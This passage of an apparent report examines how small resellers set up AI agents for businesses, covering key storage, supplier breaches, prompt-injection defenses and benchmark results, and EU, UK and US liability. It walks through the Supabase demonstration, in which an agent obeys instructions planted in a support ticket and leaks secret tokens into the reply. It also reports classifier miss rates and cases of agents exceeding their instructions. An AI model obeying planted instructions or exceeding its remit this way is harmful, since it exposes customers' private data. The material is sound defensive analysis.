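If the 35 service firms accounted for all 800 to 1,500 businesses that Kaseya thought were affected, each firm exposed an average of 23 to 43 customers. A two-person reseller with twenty customers is not much smaller. The table shows how many of the twenty a single theft would expose, depending on who holds the keys and assuming the reseller has no other way into the customers' systems.

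| Arrangement | Thief takes one key | Thief copies everything the reseller stores | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key for all customers | 20 | 20 | Reseller, for all 20 at once |
| One key per customer, issued and held by the reseller | 1 | 20 | Reseller, one at a time |
| Customer issues the key, reseller keeps a copy | 1 | 20 | Each customer |
| Customer issues the key, reseller keeps no copy | 1 | 0 | Each customer |

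A shared key is the easiest to manage but the hardest to cancel, because cancelling it stops all twenty agents until the reseller has replaced it everywhere. A theft at the data company Qubole in October 2026 shows that an attacker can reach a supplier's customers without any stored customer keys. Customers had set up roles in their AWS accounts that trusted Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an attacker used credentials from Qubole's account to take on those roles, then copied secrets and files from several customers.

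Separate keys let a reseller cut off one customer without disturbing the others, and see from the records whose key was used. But separate keys offer little protection if the reseller keeps them together. Drift had a separate token for each connection, and the attacker still obtained tokens for hundreds of organisations. Encryption helps only if the thief cannot also get the key. At Defang (2026), which helps programmers put software on cloud services, an attacker took both the encrypted GitHub tokens and the key to decrypt them.

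A customer can cancel a supplier's access tokens to limit how long a theft continues, but this does not prevent the first loss. Workday could cancel Drift's tokens as soon as it learned of the problem, but the thief had stopped exporting data five days earlier.

The safest arrangement is therefore for the reseller to keep no copy of the token. In the running example, an adviser would log in to the database vendor's website with the reseller beside her, create a token for names and review dates, and store it only on the office computer. A thief who later broke into the reseller's systems would not find it. But if the reseller kept a remote login to that computer, the thief could use the login to reach the token, and the zero in the table would become twenty.

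Defang's customers faced a similar indirect risk. Defang's app could change the code in their GitHub repositories, although Defang never held the credentials for their cloud accounts. Automated jobs in those repositories could receive the cloud credentials, so an attacker could obtain them by changing a job. Defang replaced its stolen credentials eleven days after the theft, and some of its logs were not detailed enough to rule out their use during that time.

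A careful reseller could protect its customers' keys better than the customers could themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reseller has 20 customers, and that each year a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into the reseller's systems and a 3% chance of breaking into any one customer's office computer. If only the reseller holds the keys, an average of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 customers a year have their keys stolen. If each customer holds its own, the average is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

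The averages don't account for a thief having more reason to attack a reseller when one break-in yields twenty sets of client records, so the 1% would probably rise. They also don't reflect that a theft at the reseller harms all twenty customers on the same day. If replacing a key and checking the records takes four hours per customer, the two partners need 80 hours, or a full working week each, and the last customer stays exposed until that week ends.

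Expiry dates reduce the number further. The agent needs a lasting key, but the reseller needs access only while doing its own work. If the reseller installs twenty agents evenly over a year and its access to each customer expires after 30 days, only one or two of its logins work at any time. CISA similarly advises customers to disable a provider's account whenever the provider is not using it. Someone at the advice firm would have to switch the account on for each visit, which is inconvenient when the agent breaks but less serious than having the client list stolen.

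### Keys on a hosting platform

No AI automation agency seems to have disclosed a theft of this kind in 2026, but several platforms that such an agency might use did. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October alone. A reseller that runs its customers' agents on such a platform usually has to store the agents' keys there, so the customers depend on a supplier they did not choose.

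The best-documented of these break-ins was at Railway, a hosting company. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker read files outside the closed-off area where Railway prepared customers' programs, and found a credential there. One internal system accepted it for work the credential was never meant to allow. The attacker decrypted stored secrets belonging to at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. Railway believes the attacker wanted keys for AI services to sell.

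The company could not tell at first whose secrets the attacker had read, so it told all users to replace every key. It also asked the AI providers to cancel the keys (Cooper, *Security Disclosure*, 2026). That would protect even customers who never saw the warning, but only for keys to AI services, and someone still had to change the database passwords. Northflank, another hosting company, told users on 30 October to assume that the attacker had decrypted everything, and noted that several had confirmed misuse of their AI keys (*Status Page*, 2026).

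Trigger.dev, which runs automated workflows, emailed the account owners after a theft of stored secrets (Allam, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). If the reseller owned the account, the advice firm would depend on the reseller to forward the email, much as the dentists depended on their IT firms.

A supplier can also store secrets that it cannot read. In November 2026, an attacker broke into the password manager 1Password and copied some customers' names and email addresses (1Password, 2026). The attacker did not get their saved passwords, and 1Password does not hold the keys that open them. A reseller could store the firm's administrator password in such a service so that only the firm can open it. This does not work for an agent that runs overnight on the reseller's server, because the server must read the agent's keys when nobody is there to unlock them.

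### When the reseller leaves or closes

In March 2026, Salesloft and its merger partner Clari announced that they would gradually shut down Drift. According to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026), they will refer Drift's customers to another supplier, 1mind. A customer that switches has to authorise the new product and should also remove the old one's permissions. If some customers forget, a large company still exists that can cancel many of the tokens centrally, whereas a two-person reseller may become impossible to reach.

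Deleting the reseller's copy of a key, like uninstalling an OpenClaw agent, does not cancel the key, and another copy may survive on an old laptop or in a backup. A company that stopped using Qubole but left its trusted role in place would still have been open to the October attack. *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), published by the web host Acquia after a suspected theft of credentials, tells customers and the partners who work for them to delete old credentials permanently, not just disable them.

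The advice firm can end the reseller's access in about five steps, and the order matters:

1. The firm takes over the administrator accounts, including the email addresses and phone numbers that can reset their passwords.
2. An adviser creates a new token for the agent from the firm's own account.
3. The reseller, or its replacement, puts the new token in place and checks that the agent still works.
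4. The adviser cancels the old token at the database vendor.
5. The firm removes the reseller's user accounts and any remote-control software.

The agent stops if the firm cancels the old token before creating a new one. It may also stop if the firm removes the reseller's user account before creating the new token, because some services cancel a user's tokens along with the account. If the agent fails, the firm may restore the old access and leave it in place.

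These steps also assume that the reseller can still help. If it holds the only administrator account and closes without warning, the firm has to persuade each vendor that it owns the data. If the reseller registered the accounts under its own web domain and later lets the domain expire, a stranger could buy it and receive the password-reset emails. The firm can avoid both problems by having its own administrator account from the first day, with the password in a sealed envelope if nobody in the office expects to use it.

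## The Supabase support-ticket demonstration and what model labs can secure

Cancelling a former reseller's tokens does not stop an attacker who works through the agent's own valid access. In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated such an attack on Supabase, which provides databases for websites and applications. General Analysis built the whole set-up itself, so no reseller or real victim was involved.

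### Hidden instructions in a support ticket

The imaginary business kept its customers' support tickets in the same database as some secret access tokens. Its developer used the code editor Cursor, whose agent could read and change the whole database through Supabase's MCP server. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket that contained instructions for an AI agent.
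2. The developer asked the agent to look at the tickets.
3. The agent followed the planted instructions and read the secret tokens.
4. It copied the tokens into the ticket's conversation, where the attacker could read them like any other reply.

Supabase lets customers set rules for which rows of a table each user may read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) points out that these rules stayed in force during the attack. They made no difference because the MCP server ran with more privileges than an ordinary user.

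The attack depended on three conditions that the programmer Simon Willison had called the "lethal trifecta" a month earlier: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rule would keep these same three abilities apart. The developer gave the agent access to private data by connecting it with full rights. The business let in untrusted text through its ticket form. Supabase's server let the agent write to the database by default, so the agent could send data out through the same ticket.

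The lab that trained the model controlled none of these conditions. It could only make the model less likely to obey the ticket.

Supabase's post restates Willison's conditions in "technical terms" as a model that understands language, tools it can call by itself, and access to private data. This version is less useful to an installer because nearly every agent understands language and calls tools, so private data is the only condition left to remove.

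### What Supabase changed

The post's author first wanted to dispute how General Analysis had set up the server, but then accepted that many people now build software alone, on live databases, with no security team. Supabase said nobody had reported a real customer losing data this way.

Supabase first wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands inside them, and experimented with programs that detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

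By September 2025, Supabase also let users run the agent in read-only mode, confine it to one project, and switch off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at the fourth step, because the agent could not have written in the ticket. But Supabase still considers prompt injection the main danger in that mode. The agent can still read private records, and if the same host also has an email tool, which Supabase does not control, the agent can send those records to a stranger.

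Someone also has to turn these protections on. mcp.directory's *Supabase MCP Server*, a third-party guide updated in June 2026, tells readers to set read-only mode and limit the agent to one project before connecting it to anything real. Datadog's figures on cloud settings suggest that many users will skip these steps.

Supabase's main advice was to never connect an agent to live data. That suits a programmer who can test an application on invented records. The financial advice firm in the running example has only live data, and an agent that searched invented records could not find a real client's review date.

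### Training, classifiers and separate models

A lab can train a model on tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions, and reward it for keeping to the user's request. But honest emails contain instructions too. A client may ask the adviser to send a form to an accountant, and the adviser may want the agent to do it. Training therefore makes attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee that none will. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

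Labs add classifiers, separate programs that label text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two in its coding agent. One scans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attack. The other checks risky actions before the agent carries them out and can block them.

The second classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so a hostile email cannot influence it directly. If an adviser asks for a draft reply and the agent tries to send bank details to an unknown address, the classifier can block that action because the adviser never asked for it, even without access to the email.

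In Anthropic's tests, the action classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though that is only about nine cases. A stricter version missed 1.8% of the attempts to send data out but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many, and few customers would put up with that many interruptions.

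Other designs limit what the agent can do even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. Supabase recommends one called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) to companies that run both their own model and the software around it. In CaMeL, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go.

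For the advice firm, the plan might be to extract the client's name from an email, look up the review date, and put the date in a draft to the address on file. A hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong name, but it could not add a step that sends bank details elsewhere. But the privileged model must make the plan without reading the email, so the design suits routine jobs better than a request to "do whatever this client asks". A reseller cannot add this design to a lab's finished desktop application, so the application's maker would have to.

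Database permissions can provide a simpler limit. Tansive, which makes a tool for controlling agents, applies one to the support-ticket case in *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*. A role that may read secrets cannot open the tables that hold users' text, so the agent never has access to both at once. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as Penligent summarises it, follows the same principle of limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

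### Test results from 2026

Labs publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that uses the results of earlier attempts to improve its attacks.

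*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports results from testing agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its figures are labelled "k=5", which normally means five attempts.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, without special injection safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
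| Stronger version of Shade, coding tasks, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 12.8% of attempts, with a success in 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Browser tasks in Claude Cowork, with auto mode | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | None in 110 scenarios |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 4.3% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
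| PromptArmor, office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% |

OpenAI separates direct attacks, which arrive in the user's messages, from indirect ones, which arrive in material the agent reads. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous generation. The indirect score matters more to the advice firm because its danger comes from incoming email.

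OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, since attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 33.3% of the time.

These results do not show which lab is safest. Claude models did better than all the others in the Gray Swan benchmark, where the best non-Claude model let through 9.2% of attacks in 15 attempts, but both Gemini 4 models did better than Claude in PromptArmor's test. The two companies tested different model versions with different attacks, and PromptArmor's margins of error are wide enough that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be equally resistant. A reseller can still use the results to rule out the weakest models, such as Grok 4.5, which failed 91.4% of PromptArmor's tests.

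Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's later card reports 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its reported results. These additions probably explain most of the increase.

Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Anthropic passes a request to the older model when another classifier suspects that the request involves hacking. These transfers were much rarer in tests with office-style tools than in coding tests. Even so, a reseller who picks a model for its resistance to injection may not get that model for every request.

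### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Independence means that one attack's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. The table uses Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate for indirect attacks (treated as a rate per attempt), and the rate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5.

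| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 2.87% | 25.3% | 94.6% | Almost 100% |
| 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports actual attack success rates of 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Under this assumption, the formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely to be working on a hard one.

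Attackers still succeeded more often when they could keep trying. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic argues that real attackers have fewer chances than these tests allow, because they do not know exactly what they are attacking and repeated attempts may give them away. Repeated attempts can only give attackers away if someone is watching, and the advisers do not read their agent's logs, so detection would mostly fall to the lab.

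An attacker can also send one email to many businesses. If 5,000 firms used agents that each had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attack would succeed against five firms on average, whether or not the failures were independent. But if the firms all use the same model, their agents may fail together, so one email might work against none of them and the next against hundreds. With a shared model, one improvement by the lab would also protect them all.

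A result of zero needs similar care. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even if all 720 were independent, a true rate of about 0.4% could still produce that result, and repeated attempts at one scenario are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

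### Do people read approval requests?

A host can also ask the user for permission before each action. Supabase recommends keeping these requests on, but warns that users will tire of them. People often support that warning with Anthropic's statistic that users accept 93% of permission requests, which comes from its engineering article on auto mode. The statistic was circulating by late March 2026, before the April post on agents that people often credit for it. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

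Both percentages describe users of Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Neither proves that those users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a person who studies each one will also approve 97.

An experiment that Anthropic reported in August provides better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

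The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have only narrowed it.

None of this research measured how nontechnical customers behave. An adviser would probably be worse than a programmer at judging a database query, because she cannot read it. She might do better with a request to email Mrs Shah's bank details to an address she has never seen. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people object when they understand what they are approving, though plans may just contain more mistakes. A reseller should therefore ask advisers to approve only a few actions they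 can judge, such as sending a message outside the firm.

Anthropic is moving much of this duty from the user to itself. On 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude applications on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Given the experiment, that is probably an improvement for a firm whose advisers would approve almost anything. But the published experiment covers coding, and the classifier's most common error was wrongly treating something the user had said as permission. If an adviser tells the agent to "sort out the Shah transfer", the classifier may misjudge whether that permits sending her bank details to a new pension provider. Anthropic still recommends human review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to a company's live systems.

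### Taking away one of the three conditions

The lab cannot decide which ability a particular customer can do without, but the reseller can ask the customer. The reseller has three options at the advice firm.

**Private data.** The reseller could deny the mailbox agent access to the client database. The agent could still summarise and answer routine emails, but an adviser would have to look up review dates herself. A hostile email could then expose other emails, but not the database.

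The reseller could keep untrusted text away from the agent by connecting it to the database but not to the mailbox. An adviser would type the client's name, get the review date and paste it into her reply. The agent would also need to avoid any database field into which staff paste clients' emails, since the text in General Analysis's attack came from the database itself. A token limited to names and review dates would exclude such fields.

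Allowing only emails from known clients is weaker, because a criminal may have taken over a client's account.

The reseller could let the agent write drafts but not send them. This keeps most of the convenience, and the adviser only has to check a plain-English draft before sending it. The reseller would also have to block other ways for data to leak. An agent that can open web pages can put private data in the address it requests, and one that can edit a shared calendar can leave the data where an outsider will read it.

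The third option, combined with the narrow token, probably suits the firm best. If the model followed instructions in a hostile email and the adviser sent the draft without reading it, the attacker could get names and review dates from the database, but not bank details. The agent could still quote other emails in the draft, so she would need to check for those.

The reseller has to enforce the limit through the host's settings or the token's permissions. A standing instruction such as "never send emails" is only more text for the model, which may fail to follow it for the same reason it follows an attacker's instructions. The limit also has to survive later changes. If an adviser adds a web-search tool six months later, the agent regains a way to send data out, so the reseller should leave the firm a list of tools it must not combine.

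## A small reseller under European, British and American law

Suppose the two-person reseller sells the agent under its own name. It packs its standing instructions, its settings and the volunteer's database program into an installer that displays its logo, and it keeps a copy of the advice firm's token on a partner's laptop. In November 2026 a thief copies the token and downloads the records of 1,200 clients, including their bank details. (The figures are invented.) The lab is unlikely to pay, because its documents leave the choice of tools and permissions to the customer. The claims anyone can make against the reseller depend largely on where the advice firm does business.

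### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The advice firm is the controller, and the reseller's role depends on its access to the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that a specialist who fixes a software fault and might see some personal data by accident is not a processor. It does count a company that provides general IT support and inevitably sees personal data while doing so. A reseller that installed the agent and left could compare itself to the specialist, but this would be much harder for one that kept a login and a token that gave access to every client record.

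A processor needs a written contract that covers the controller's instructions, security, help with breaches, and the return or deletion of data when the service ends. An invoice that says only "AI setup, two days" contains none of these terms, and the Board holds both parties responsible for the missing contract. The deletion rule nearly covers the ninth duty, removing access, which none of the responsibility documents clearly assigned. But the rule applies only to personal data, and a reseller could delete every client record and still forget to revoke the token.

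After the theft, the reseller must tell the firm "without undue delay". The firm has 72 hours to notify its regulator, normally counted from when the reseller tells it. It must also tell the clients if the risk to them is high, as it probably is with stolen bank details. A reseller that doesn't notice the theft, or doesn't report it, can therefore leave clients uninformed for months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches.

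Clients can claim compensation from both companies. If both share responsibility for the harm, either may have to pay the full amount, and can then recover the other's share. A client will probably claim from the firm, because she knows it and may never have heard of the reseller. The firm can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, which is difficult if nobody there asked what the token gave access to.

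### When an installation becomes a product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, and most of its duties fall on the manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer, reproduced in Springlex's *Cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply to importers and distributors*, includes anyone who has others develop a product and markets it under their own name. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, also treats a person who assembles bought-in components into a new product under their own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

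The reseller's branded installer fits that description well. But the same two days of work could fall outside the Act if the reseller installed the lab's application and the volunteer's program unchanged and charged for its time, because it would then be selling a service. The lab would remain the manufacturer of its application. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a private individual who gives software away, so the volunteer would have no duties under it.

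The reseller could also run everything on its own server and let the advisers use it through a web browser. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) generally does not treat remotely run software as a product. It leaves cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, which covers providers of medium size and above. Neither law would therefore cover a two-person host, although the GDPR would still apply. This gap is unfortunate because such a host usually stores many customers' keys.

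The reseller probably could not successfully argue that a one-off job for one customer is not a product. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft, relies on an older EU guide under which each individual product counts, whether a company makes one or a series.

The Act relaxes some rules for "tailor-made" products. According to Sorena, a compliance website, such a product must be fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business and have explicitly different contract terms. Minor customisation and plugins are not enough, so a reseller that installs the same package everywhere and changes only the database connection would probably fail the test. *How does the CRA handle products*, from OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, says it is not yet clear how far the category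 covers software written under contract.

Passing the test would help the reseller more than the firm, because the parties to a tailor-made deal can agree to do without a secure default configuration and to make the customer pay for security updates. Those terms may be reasonable when a factory's engineers order a control system, but the advisers would be giving up protections they had never heard of.

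### Reporting now, support from 2027

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report two kinds of security problem since 11 September 2026, including in products sold before that date (Jones Day, 2026). These are vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. Reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Manufacturers must also tell the affected users.

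The Act counts an incident as severe if it could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive data, so the theft probably qualifies even though the token came from the reseller's laptop. If the thief had instead found the token in an unprotected file that the installer had created, the report would concern a weakness in the product.

Article 21 makes an importer or distributor a manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name, but Hannes Snellman's *Art. 21 CRA* lists the article as applying only from December 2027. The later date does little to help the reseller, because it assembled the package itself and so fits the ordinary definition of a manufacturer without Article 21.

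The reseller is in less danger of a fine. The Act's own fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, also start in December 2027. Even then, authorities cannot fine a small manufacturer for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they can fine it for never reporting.

From that date the reseller would also have to assess the risks of its product, ship it with safe settings and check the components it uses, including the volunteer's program. It would have to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless customers could be expected to stop using the agent sooner. In the earlier example of a reseller with twenty customers and ten shared tools, reviewing and installing updates took about 14 hours per customer in the first year and 13 hours in each later one. Over five years that adds up to about 66 hours per customer, roughly four times as long as the original installation.

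Configuring an integration differently for each customer adds to the work. Orrick reports that the Commission treats software variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products. A manufacturer may reuse its risk assessment for similar products if the differences do not affect security. But one customer's token may give access only to names and dates while another's gives access to bank details, and that difference directly affects security.

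The Act therefore gives the reseller several duties that the responsibility documents left unclear, including vetting the volunteer's program. But a reseller can avoid these duties by removing its logo and billing for its time, which makes the customer no safer.

### The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive

Neither of these EU laws would do much for the advice firm after the theft.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The high-risk list includes uses such as screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, but not finding a client's review date or drafting an email. If the advisers later told the agent to rank job applicants, the firm could become the provider by changing the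 agent's purpose.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so this requirement would not apply to the volunteer. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed most high-risk duties of this kind until 2 December 2027.

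The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a copy of the agent sold that November remains under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. A company that sells under its own name again counts as the manufacturer.

However, only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used purely for business do not count. The advice firm could not recover its costs. Its clients could not claim just because a thief had read their records, since a leak does not count as destruction of data and is covered by the GDPR instead. A person whose home agent deleted her family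 photographs would have a better case.

A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree in advance not to pass a compensation claim back to that company, though the injured person can still claim from either of them. This helps a small firm that sells a component to a large manufacturer, but a two-person reseller that buys the component gives up the chance to share the loss with its supplier if it agrees.

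### Britain

British data protection law still follows the GDPR's division between controllers and processors, and regulators have begun to fine processors. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. Advanced was far larger than the resellers this report covers, but the duty it broke applies to processors of any size.

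The UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate managed service providers, companies that look after other businesses' IT systems under a continuing contract. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due to return to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), so it was not yet law in early December. Even after it passes, the providers' duties will start only when ministers make further regulations, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October on incidents involving AI, but that too will depend on later regulations and consultation.

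The reseller would fall outside the bill for two reasons. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) excludes companies that install or integrate systems without managing them afterwards, and it also excludes small and micro businesses. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover of no more than €10 million.

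A regulator could still designate a small company as a critical supplier, but that power exists to protect services such as hospitals and water companies. A regulator is very unlikely to use it on a reseller because it supplies one nine-person advice firm.

Without the exemption for small firms, a reseller that signed a maintenance contract and installed updates every month would count as a managed service provider, while one that took its fee and disappeared would not. The exemption avoids penalizing the more conscientious reseller, but it leaves both unregulated.

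Larger providers will have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours. They will then have to identify and inform the customers likely to be harmed. If the advice firm's database vendor uses a large managed service provider, the firm may eventually benefit indirectly from these rules, but they don't help it when the thief steals from its reseller.

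### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by companies of almost any size. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This resembles the cheapest-cost-avoider test. The reseller could have narrowed the token in minutes, which the advice firm's clients had no way to do.

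In 2019 the FTC settled a case against LightYear Dealer Technologies, which supplied software to car dealers. An employee had connected a storage device to the company's network without securing it. A hacker gained access to unencrypted data that the company held for 130 dealers, covering about 12.5 million people, and downloaded records on more than 69,000 of them. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it. It imposed no fine because it generally cannot for a first violation of this kind. Such an order may change how a reseller treats future customers, but it does not compensate existing ones.

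The FTC's more specific Safeguards Rule applies to many financial businesses, including investment advisers that do not have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Larger advisers, generally those managing more than about $110 million, register with the SEC and follow its Regulation S-P, which also requires them to oversee suppliers. The average American advisory firm in Pollock's figures manages $365 million, so by that measure it would have to register with the SEC.

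The Safeguards Rule requires a smaller adviser to choose suppliers that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. An adviser with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers does not need a written risk assessment, continuous monitoring or yearly penetration tests, a written incident plan, or an annual report to its board, but it must still oversee its suppliers. The firm in the example, with 1,200 clients, would qualify for these exemptions but would still have to ask the reseller about the token. It would also have to notify the FTC within 30 days, because the theft exposed unencrypted information on at least 500 people.

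If the customer were a medical practice and the agent searched patients' records, a reseller with access to those records would be a "business associate" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The reseller would need a written agreement with the practice on how it may use and protect the data, and the federal health department could penalise the reseller directly. In 2023 iHealth Solutions, which provided billing and IT services to medical practices, paid $75,000 after leaving a server with 267 patients' data open to the internet. It paid about $281 per patient, compared with 75 cents per person for Capital One's fine.

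The thresholds differ in what they measure:

| Law | Exemption for small businesses | What still applies to a two-person reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its British version | None from the security and breach duties | All of a processor's duties, if it has regular access |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No fine for missing the 24-hour deadline | A manufacturer's duties, if it sells a product |
| NIS2 Directive | Most small cloud and managed service providers | Usually nothing |
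| UK bill | Small and micro managed service providers | Nothing, unless a regulator designates it |
| FTC's general powers | None | The ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
| Safeguards Rule | Some duties, for businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers | Whatever its customers put in the contract |
| HIPAA | None | A business associate's duties, if it handles patients' data |

The British test is based on the provider's staff and turnover, while the FTC's is based on the number of people whose data a business holds. The FTC's test is a better guide to how much harm a theft could do. If a two-person reseller kept tokens for twenty firms with 1,200 clients each, a thief who stole them could reach 24,000 people's records.

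### Liability caps and indemnities

The contract may settle what the law leaves open. Suppose the reseller charged £1,600, and the theft costs the firm £90,000 in investigators, lawyers, notices and compensation to clients. A common clause limits the reseller's liability to the fees paid, so the firm would recover less than 2% of its loss. The clients never agreed to that clause and can still claim full compensation from the firm.

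English courts can set aside such a cap if it appears in a supplier's standard terms and is unreasonable. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, they must consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In a 1996 Court of Appeal case, St Albans council had lost money because of an error in software from International Computers Limited (ICL). The courts refused to enforce ICL's £100,000 cap, partly because the company had £50 million of insurance. A two-person company with no insurance has a better argument for a low cap, although its customer needs the money just as much.

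The firm could ask for an indemnity, a promise that the reseller will reimburse certain losses. This avoids an argument about whether the reseller was negligent, but it doesn't give the reseller any more money to pay with. The firm might do better to ask for a higher cap on liability for data theft, set at the limit of the reseller's insurance, and for proof of that insurance. The reseller can afford to agree because the insurer would bear most of the cost.

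### Insurance and AI exclusions

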